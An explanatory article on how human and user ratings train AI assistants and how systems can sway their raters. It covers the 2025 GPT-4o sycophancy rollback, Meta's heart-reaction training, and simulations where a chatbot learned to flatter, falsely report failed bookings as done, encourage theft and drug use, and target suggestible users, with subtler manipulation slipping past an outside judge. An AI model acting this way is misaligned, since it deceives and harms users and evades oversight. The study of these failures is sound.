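# Separating human raters from the users an AI system influences

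## How ratings train a model and how a model can change its raters

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on human judgments. People read its answers and mark the better ones, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers like those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater is anyone whose judgments are used to train or test the system, and a user is anyone who talks to it for their own purposes, though the same person can be both.

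RLHF uses raters to measure the quality of a model's answers, which works only if the model doesn't change how they judge. But someone who talks with an assistant every day may pick up beliefs from it, grow fond of its manner or come to expect praise. Such a change counts as influence if it would not have happened without the system. When the people being influenced also supply the ratings, the system can earn higher ratings by changing their judgment without improving its answers. One remedy is to take the ratings from other people. How much that helps depends on where in the process the influence occurs.

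### From two answers to a trained system

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

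The second step rests on a simple piece of statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. A rater sees one prompt with two answers, a and b, and picks one. The model assumes that each answer has a score r and that the scores fix the odds of the choice:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

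In the third step, developers train the system to maximize its average score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a system trained hard enough against it will produce answers that score well without being good. No human rates anything during this step. People rate answers again when developers repeat the cycle by gathering new comparisons on the latest version, fitting a new reward model and training again. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this repetition as an option. By then, some of the people making the comparisons may have spent months using an earlier version.

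### Why developers want both users and paid raters

Paid raters usually work through data vendors. They follow long written instructions and compare answers side by side. Users mostly leave a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard RLHF cannot use this unpaired data directly. Developers who want to train on it typically fit a model that predicts how likely an answer is to get a thumbs up.

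Williams and colleagues list three advantages of user feedback: it costs the developer nothing, it tracks the satisfaction and use on which the business depends, and it could help tailor answers to each person. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that paid raters apply guidelines written by researchers, and their ratings may not match what matters to the everyday users the system is for.

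Users' reactions, by contrast, are sparse and hard to control. Han's team at Meta worked with a heart reaction that users gave to about one message in a thousand, and they warn that some feedback is adversarial. Another Meta group, Nie, Guan and colleagues, built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). They used paid raters' comparisons as the main reward and users' reactions as a supporting one, because the reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, while the team could choose and check the comparisons. That control is expensive, and Lambert puts a small vendor contract at around $500,000. The balance between the two sources matters particularly for flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concedes, about an update to GPT-4o, that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

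Paid raters can still be in much the same position as users. In Nie and colleagues' project, some paid raters read finished conversations and judged the final reply, while others chatted with the character themselves and judged each reply as it came. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice. But if a second person has to judge every turn, a conversation can hardly continue in real time.

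### The candid answer and the flattering one

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look over her plan for a café. The assistant can tell her candidly that the rent exceeds any likely takings, or flatter her by calling the plan inspired. At first, she would score the candid answer 1 and the flattering answer 0. Weeks of conversation could then change her scoring in either of two ways. A uniform shift raises her scores for all answers equally, perhaps because she has grown fond of the assistant. A selective shift raises her scores for some kinds of answer more than for others, perhaps because she has come to expect praise. The table shows the effect of each shift, using invented numbers and taking σ(score) as the probability of a thumbs up.

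| The user's state | Score, candid | Score, flattering | Chance she prefers the candid answer | Thumbs up, candid | Thumbs up, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Uniform shift of 2 | 3 | 2 | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Selective shift of 2 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% | 88% |

The uniform shift doesn't affect a side-by-side comparison, because the rater's added fondness applies equally to both answers and cancels out, but it does affect thumbs ratings. If flattery caused the fondness, an assistant that flatters gets a thumbs up 88% of the time, while one that has been candid throughout, and so never caused the shift, gets one 73% of the time. The selective shift distorts both kinds of rating.

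A system has an incentive to influence its raters when training rewards it for changing them. More generally, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. *Agent Incentives* (2021) tests for incentives with a diagram of causes and effects. A design admits an incentive to control users' opinions exactly when some path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through those opinions, to its reward. Such an incentive can exist even if the system has no plan or wish to influence anyone. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) also distinguishes between an incentive that is present and one that a system pursues. For example, an assistant may never discover that flattery would have raised its reward.

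The other fault is biased measurement. The raters have changed, so their ratings mislead, whether or not training rewarded the change. Imagine that the café owner spent a year with one company's flattering assistant and then took a job rating a rival's new system. Nothing in the new system's training rewards changing her, and it has not had the chance. Her comparisons still favour flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put this in Bradley-Terry terms by letting each score depend on the rater's state s:

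P(a preferred to b, in state s) = σ(r(a, s) − r(b, s)).

The reward model then fits the average of these probabilities over the states the raters were in. They are concerned with stress from annotation work, but the formula applies to any lasting change in a rater. If states vary independently around a stable preference, the variation acts as noise, and a larger dataset reduces its effect. But averaging doesn't remove a shift that many raters share, so the reward model learns it. Developers would have trouble noticing this, since preference datasets seldom record what their raters had previously seen.

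Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form judgments on the spot from whatever cues are at hand, especially on questions of value. If so, a rater may have no prior standards for an AI system to change. This is some reason to doubt that the system corrupts a "true" preference. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the system influences her, because influence only requires that her judgment differ from the one she would have made without the system.

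The distinction matters because ordinary RLHF gives a model less incentive to influence people than one might expect. In the standard set-up, the prompts come from a fixed dataset and an answer has no effect on the next prompt, so each answer is credited only with its own score. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) applies this reasoning to systems that learn from users' ratings of single actions. An action can still change what users will like later, but that change doesn't affect the action's own reward, so training does not select for it. The remaining problem is biased measurement, which can reinforce itself even without an incentive to influence. Users accustomed to flattery rate it higher, so the next reward model scores it higher and the next version of the system flatters more.

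A stronger incentive to influence raters returns when the reward covers a whole conversation, because an early compliment can then raise a later rating. It can also return when developers choose which version to keep. Krueger and colleagues observe that a procedure that selects among finished learners may respond to effects that each learner's own training misses. Nie and colleagues tested new versions on users for seven days at a time. If developers use such results to choose a version, and a week is long enough to change users' tastes, selection will favour versions that change those tastes in ways that improve the results.

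### Three designs and the links they cut

The problem comes from a loop in which the system influences a person's standards, those standards shape the person's ratings, and the ratings train the system. Users will keep talking to the system whatever the developers do, so changing the raters doesn't stop it from influencing users' standards, but it can break the loop at a later step.

With a separate pool, developers recruit raters who don't use the system, so changes in users' standards don't affect the ratings that train it. If the assistant flatters the café owner, her approval has no effect on its training. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that a related kind of separation removes the incentive to change raters' standards, provided the standards shift uniformly. The drawback is that a stranger may not know what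 the café owner needed from the answer.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, stress that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them as a side effect of doing something else. Their safety guarantee therefore also requires that such side effects be unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability and regard as hard to prove. Giving a system an incentive to keep everyone's preferences fixed instead would hardly be an improvement. Krueger and colleagues prefer a system that simply has no incentive to change preferences, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

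Held-out raters judge the finished system, and developers keep those judgments out of training. The training raters still shape the system, so if they favour flattery, it will still learn to flatter. Held-out raters can reveal this only if they do not favour flattery too. If developers repeatedly revise the system until the held-out raters approve, those raters' judgments also become part of its training, though they shape it slowly.

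The third design uses a fresh rater for each episode, meaning someone who took no part in earlier episodes with the system. An episode is one conversation or task, from its start to the rating it receives. Because the rater changes, influence on a rater in one episode does not affect ratings in the next. The nearest precedent is context swapping, in which Krueger and colleagues rotate learning systems among copies of an environment so that no learner stays long enough to benefit from changes it has made there. Farquhar and colleagues found that this weakens the incentive to make such changes but does not remove it, because each environment comes round again after a fixed number of steps. A developer who drew supposedly fresh raters from a small panel would face the same limit. The system can also still influence a fresh rater within an episode, for example through an hour of pleasant conversation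 before the rating.

Even if developers combine the designs, some influence will still reach the raters. Raters have to read the answers they judge, and a flattering or confident answer can win over even a rater who has never used the system. Raters who work from the same instructions will share any leanings in those instructions, including any that the developers took from users of an earlier version. A rater who judges thousands of answers may grow used to the system's style without ever using it. Separate raters also live in the same culture as the users, and a widely used assistant can change that culture's tastes. Finally, raters may use an AI system to help form their judgments, and developers may train on text that such a system helped to write. Either way, the system's habits enter the data without changing anyone's mind.

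## User ratings in the reward: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw it. On 2 May, the company published an explanation of how it had changed the rewards, who had tested the result and why it had launched the update despite some testers' unease. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch.

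### A thumbs signal joins the others

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weights on these signals determine what the model learns when the signals conflict. For the April update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

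OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It does not say what that primary signal consisted of. A signal can lose influence without anyone lowering its weight, as the café example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 0.1 higher than the flattering one, while a model of users' thumbs predicts approval of 73% for the candid answer and 88% for the flattering one. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1, the candid answer leads in total reward by

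0.1 − 0.15w.

Candour's lead disappears when w reaches two thirds. Above that, training rewards flattery more, even though the primary signal still scores candour higher by the same margin. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account gives no weights.

The 88% could come from a user whose tastes were changed by months of praise or from one who liked praise all along, and OpenAI's account doesn't show which. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year by then, so many of the people rating it had used it for a long time, but nobody has shown that it had altered their tastes. The incident is therefore good evidence about what thumbs ratings can reward, but much weaker evidence that the system had influenced its raters.

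### Users against expert testers

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who got the update seemed to like it.

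*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety tests. A version known internally as HH stood out in A/B testing. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

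The other evaluators were staff who chat with each new model before launch, a practice OpenAI calls a "vibe check". By the company's account, some of them felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. However, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If their reporting is right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific diagnosis rather than the hunch its own account describes.

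OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on the same kind of user judgment. A model trained to earn a thumbs up from ChatGPT users should earn more of them from other ChatGPT users, whether or not its advice has improved. The good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but not whether user ratings were a good signal to train on.

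The expert testers were closer to held-out raters, since OpenAI used their judgments to test the model. But they spent significant time talking to each new version, so if familiarity alone corrupted judgment, theirs should have been among the worst. Unlike most users, who presumably wanted help with something, they were checking the model's behaviour against the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. This is a reason to choose raters for the standard they apply as well as for their distance from the system. A single launch can't separate the effects of these two factors, but experiments on why people favour sycophantic assistants can.

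Users were also more divided than the A/B test suggested. OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as everyone had HH. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". An average over a small test group can hide a minority who strongly dislike a change. Some critics may also have been reading other people's conversations online, and flattery is easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else.

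Late on Sunday 27 April, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Its fuller account in May focused on launches. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

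Most of these measures give more influence to evaluators whose judgments are not used in training, but none of them removes user ratings from the reward. Keeping them is defensible, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, and a company that ignored it would lose information about its failures.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is more doubtful. A later rating can catch advice that felt good and turned out badly, but rewarding that rating can also restore the incentive to influence raters, as rewarding whole conversations does. Longer-term measures also don't necessarily expose flattery. HH did well on daily return, which is a longer-term measure than a thumbs up on one answer.

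### How much the ratings explain

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that each of the combined changes may have contributed and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that teams inside the company found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, but don't describe the evidence for it.

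Some of the sycophancy predates HH. OpenAI restored a March release known internally as GG, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included GG. User approval may have contributed to this earlier sycophancy, because OpenAI had relied on it before. VentureBeat reported on an August 2024 update that the company had justified as one ChatGPT users "tend to prefer". In its first statement in April 2025, OpenAI also presented thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, whereas in its May account it described a thumbs signal that HH introduced. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had used such ratings earlier in some other form, but it does not say so.

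Another reason for caution is that models can become sycophantic before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. Once trained on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, Tülu 3, preference training increased agreement with users' stated opinions from 84.8% to 92.0% but made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

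These were small models, and they learned from fixed sets of compared answers instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of a live product. So the result doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause of the April update's sycophancy. But it gives a reason not to infer faulty ratings from a model's sycophancy alone, especially as OpenAI's updates also include new training on example answers, some of them written by existing models.

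*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states that preference training will make a model more sycophantic if, before training, sycophantic answers are more common among those the reward model scores highest than among the model's answers overall. For example, if 20% of all its answers flatter the user but 40% of the top-scoring ones do, training will increase flattery. Different reward signals can therefore push the same starting model in opposite directions, which may be why Yang and colleagues found increases in some comparisons and decreases in others. A thumbs signal that favours agreeable answers would meet the condition.

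### Meta raises one weight at a time

Meta's experiment with heart ("Love") reactions comes closer to isolating the effect of user ratings. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight on the Love signal. The other two rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from models fitted to paid raters' judgments.

The team chose Love reactions partly because they correlated with users returning. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages that got a Love reaction was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs up. The team then trained a model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict which answers would get a Love reaction.

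To test the score, Han's team used ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to increase Love reactions. They scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts and compared its average score with the change in Love reactions when real users had tried it. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. A developer could therefore tell quite reliably, before release, whether an ordinary update would increase Love reactions. The team also tested, with live users, whether the score would stay reliable once a model was trained to raise it.

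| Weight on Love signal | Change in Love reactions | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The training did increase the number of hearts, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The prediction model learned this association, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and Han and colleagues noticed a more positive, bubbly tone.

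Love reactions are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The accompanying drop in helpfulness is 0.25 points. Han and colleagues describe it as a 16% loss, but a percentage means little for a score whose zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points on a given prompt would lead paid raters to prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, the gap is 0.07 points, and raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time.

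Part of that loss may not reflect a conflict between users and paid raters. The team found that Love and helpfulness usually rose together, and attributed the trade-off to a fixed training budget, where effort spent on one goal leaves less for the other. The conflict with safety was more direct. Users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, so the Love model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

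Han and colleagues advise developers to use the Love score only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. They say the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. OpenAI's launch shows how this advice can fail. OpenAI also used other checks, but the formal ones didn't measure sycophancy.

### Thumbs up for conversations that could mislead

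Neither company's figures show whether users approve of conversations that leave them worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) investigated this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects.

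Beliefs, values and actions each have a scale from none to severe. For beliefs, Claude validating a questionable claim is moderate, and Claude confirming a delusion is severe. A user who regularly asks Claude to rule on right and wrong is a moderate case for values, and a user who regularly hands over significant decisions is a moderate case for actions. Another Claude model did the grading, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

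Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common kind, distorted belief, appeared in about one in 1,300. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, a much higher share than for conversations about software.

To measure users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in conversations with moderate or severe potential against the baseline for all rated conversations. The share was above the baseline for all three kinds of potential. This pattern held across topics, so a preference for personal conversations over technical ones doesn't fully explain it.

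Sharma and colleagues then picked out conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval fell well below the baseline where users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on value judgments that weren't theirs, but stayed above it where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The 

second result resembles biased measurement, in which people rate an assistant highly after it has misled them. However, the markers explain some of the contrast. Many of the bad actions were recognised by expressions of regret, which naturally go with a thumbs down. Anthropic's summary gives "you've opened my eyes" as a sign of an adopted belief, and a user who writes that is likely to be pleased.

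Sharma and colleagues describe other limits of the study. A rating covers the whole conversation, so it can't show which answer the user liked. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People choose whether to rate, and Anthropic suspects that the sample contains too many conversations that went notably well or badly. The data come from one company's assistant, and they cover single conversations, so they can't show how a user's standards change over months.

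A final test helps show whether other rewards would correct the users' leaning. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and sampled 32 answers to each. They used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best answer from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers among those selected would grow with batch size if the model scored them higher than other answers, and shrink if it scored them lower. The share changed little. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that adding thumbs ratings to the reward is dangerous. In the café calculation, the primary signal gave the candid answer a lead of 0.1. Without that lead, any positive weight on the thumbs signal would tip training towards flattery.

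### User ratings in 2026

Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training assistants, though developers now often add synthetic data generated from written principles. They warn that thumbs ratings could create bad incentives if developers trained preference models on them. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared, and that reducing it won't be enough, because many users actively ask the assistant to make their judgments for them.

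OpenAI has kept announcing changes of style, as it promised. In January 2026 it announced that it was making the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, this time through the system prompt. In May it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant would sound more natural and write fewer overlong replies. OpenAI did not say in either announcement what part user ratings played. It also publishes safety reports with some updates to its default models, such as *GPT-5.6* (2026) in August. In its April report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI states that the results come from offline evaluations except where noted. Outsiders therefore learn how a model performed on OpenAI's tests, but not how much users' approval counted in training or at launch.

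OpenAI still has commercial reasons to count user ratings in the reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Meta has published the most detail. Nie and colleagues tried to predict five user reactions to its chat characters, including hearts, thumbs and written comments. They kept only the two predictions that were reliable enough, which were whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up. They used these to help choose which sampled answers the next version should learn to imitate. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Choosing examples this way affects the model less strongly than training it directly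 to get a thumbs up, but it still passes users' tastes on to the model. The models Yang and colleagues studied acquired sycophancy from example answers. In other systems, sycophancy acquired that way could have begun with user ratings.

Nie's team has a rule for when its measures disagree, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025. The team adopted the rule after a failed release. The twelfth version of its model beat its predecessor on 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model fitted to users' conversations, but on only 43.7% according to one fitted to conversations with internal testers. After its release, the number of people engaging barely changed, and how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a wide gap between the two reward models' results as a warning, along with any win rate above 65%. This protects against a model that has learned to exploit its reward model, but offers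 less protection against one that has learned to please users at their expense, because the team still measures success by how much people use the characters.

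## Training on simulated users, with a second judge as a filter

The evidence from OpenAI and Meta mixes users' ratings with other rewards and averages over users, so it can't show what the ratings do alone or whom they harm. Williams and colleagues tested both questions in simulation, months before the GPT-4o update. One language model played the users, and another learned from their ratings. In some runs, an outside judge, also a language model, screened the conversations before training.

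### Four kinds of conversation

The chatbot in most runs was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it across four settings.

In therapy talk, a user describes a destructive habit, such as gambling or theft. The chatbot also sees a short profile of the user, which simulates the memory that commercial assistants keep. In booking help, a user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. In action advice, a user is undecided about something risky, such as skipping medication, and another model predicts whether the user goes ahead after reading the chatbot's answer. In political questions, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in a way that reveals the user's own views.

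A model told to take the user's point of view rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot towards the good examples and away from the bad ones using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can use thumbs ratings directly. They collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

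### What the ratings rewarded

The table gives average ratings when every user is susceptible, meaning that a harmful answer can win their approval.

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking help | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The clearest case is booking help, where the tool never worked and users marked the chatbot down for reporting the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, and its ratings nearly tripled. In therapy conversations, it came to encourage drug use, theft and violence, and on political questions it agreed with even extreme views. When users asked for advice on what to do, it left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and more of them took the risk. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew worse with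 more.

Only some of this behaviour is influence. The simulated therapy users wanted endorsement from the start, and the chatbot learned to supply it. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than the older term "feedback tampering", which suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. Booking help does involve influence, because users end up with a false belief and rate the answer based on it. Action advice does too. The chatbot's first answer affects what the user does, and the user's experience of doing it affects the next rating, so the chatbot has an incentive to influence the user within a single episode.

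However, each conversation in a run began from a new situation, so every simulated user was in effect a new rater, unaffected by earlier conversations. The chatbot could still learn what works on a type of person and use it on the next person of that type.

### A susceptible 2%

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for every therapy user to be susceptible, since many people would rate a difficult truth above support for a habit they know is harming them. They reran the setting with a mixed population. Profiles described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it endorsed their habit. The other users were independent people who approved of answers that were kind but set limits.

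Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers while treating the other 98% appropriately. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The versions differed only in the character traits in his profile. The chatbot praised the version open to feedback for recognising the harm and offered to explore its causes, but it advised the suggestible version to shout more.

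Average ratings rose from 4.30 to 6.50 among susceptible users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. Weighting the groups 2% to 98% gives an overall rise from 6.74 to 7.13, and susceptible users account for only about a ninth of it. A developer watching the average would see a modest improvement. Splitting the ratings by type of user wouldn't expose the harm either, because the harmed users' ratings rose too.

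Standard tests also missed the harmful behavior. One measures how far a user's stated opinion about a quiz question shifts the model's accuracy. The average shift was 14 percentage points before training and 13 after training in which 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. On a test of toxic language, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 12% to 10%. These tests contain no profiles of suggestible people, so they give the chatbot no cue to behave badly. In an online discussion of their work, Williams and colleagues guess that adding such profiles to the test prompts would reveal much more. They also think it would be practical for developers to test a model periodically with each user's stored memory, though this would probably catch only some of the harm. Outsiders could hardly run such a test, and Micah Carroll, one of the lead authors, says in remarks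 quoted by Slashdot that only the companies could detect harmful conversations with a small fraction of users.

The chatbot could target susceptible users without a profile that described them as gullible. In follow-up runs with half the users susceptible, the researchers replaced that description with a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another version, both groups began with identical messages and no profile, so only the user's reply could distinguish them. The chatbot then gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off, although attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose and this behaviour arose from ordinary personalisation.

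How much a small minority matters depends on whether the chatbot can recognise it. The published ratings allow a rough calculation. The version trained only on susceptible users scored 8.61 with them but 1.42 with everyone else, compared with 4.30 and 6.79 for the original model. Suppose a chatbot can't tell users apart and must treat them all in one of these two ways. If a share p of users is susceptible, the harmful version earns the higher average only when

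4.31p > 5.37(1 − p),

which requires p to exceed about 55%. At 2%, the other users' low ratings would easily outweigh the gain. If the chatbot can tell users apart, it can please each group separately and no such threshold applies.

Williams and colleagues add that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about the city. Similarly, 2% of a thousand rated conversations is only 20 examples, but 2% of a million is 20,000, which may be enough to learn from.

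### Filtering by an outside judge

The obvious safeguard is to have someone other than the user review a conversation before the chatbot learns from it. An outsider should see that an answer encouraging theft is bad, even if the user liked it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the reviewer and removed from the training data any conversation it judged harmful.

They tried several versions of the judge. One answered a general question about harm, another worked from a set of written principles, and a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. A fourth used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version clearly beat the others, and combining the 1-to-5 scale with the negative examples didn't give the advantages of both.

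In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot trained on the rest still became harmful, and by the end of training the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. The researchers explain that users still gave higher ratings to the more indulgent of the acceptable answers, and that training on those ratings made the chatbot more indulgent until the judge objected to its answers. Removing all the harmful examples may therefore not be enough if users still rate the more indulgent harmless ones higher.

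In booking help and action advice, the judge missed much of the harm. The filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but a subtler form of manipulation replaced those claims. This happened even though the judge could see the tool's error and its instructions explained that the user could not. The subtler manipulation may be worse in one respect, since a customer eventually discovers that a booking doesn't exist but may not notice the manipulation.

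In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole. If developers detect and remove one manipulative behaviour but leave the incentive in place, another may appear that is harder to detect. The paper's more measured conclusion is that such safeguards can help but can also backfire, and that developers should be cautious about training on feedback that a model can game.

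The test's outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, was not fully independent. It also played the user in action advice, under different instructions, and graded much of the chatbot's final behaviour in all four settings. Any blind spot it had could therefore affect both the filter and the measurement of how well the filter worked. A stronger judge, or a human one, might have caught more harm in booking help and action advice. It would not have solved the problem in therapy talk, where the judge already recognised most of the harm.

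### Why a filter is not a separate pool

A filter removes some conversations, but the users' ratings still determine which of the rest training favours. Suppose the café owner receives three answers about her plan. One says plainly that the rent is too high, one is encouraging and mentions the rent in passing, and one urges her to sign the lease today. She rates them 5, 7 and 9. An outside judge rejects the third as harmful. Training on the other two still favours the encouraging answer over the plain one, because the judge accepted both and only her ratings rank them.

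A separate pool of raters would replace her ratings altogether. If its members rated the same answers 8, 6 and 2, training would favour the plain one. They would only have to judge that the encouraging answer was worse, which is easier than judging that it was harmful. This is some reason to expect a separate pool to do better than a filter where manipulation is subtle.

Williams and colleagues tested the filter but not the separate pool of raters. The version that turned rejected conversations into negative examples came closest to using separate raters, because the judge's opinion overrode the user's, but only for the conversations it rejected. Users' ratings still selected all the positive examples.

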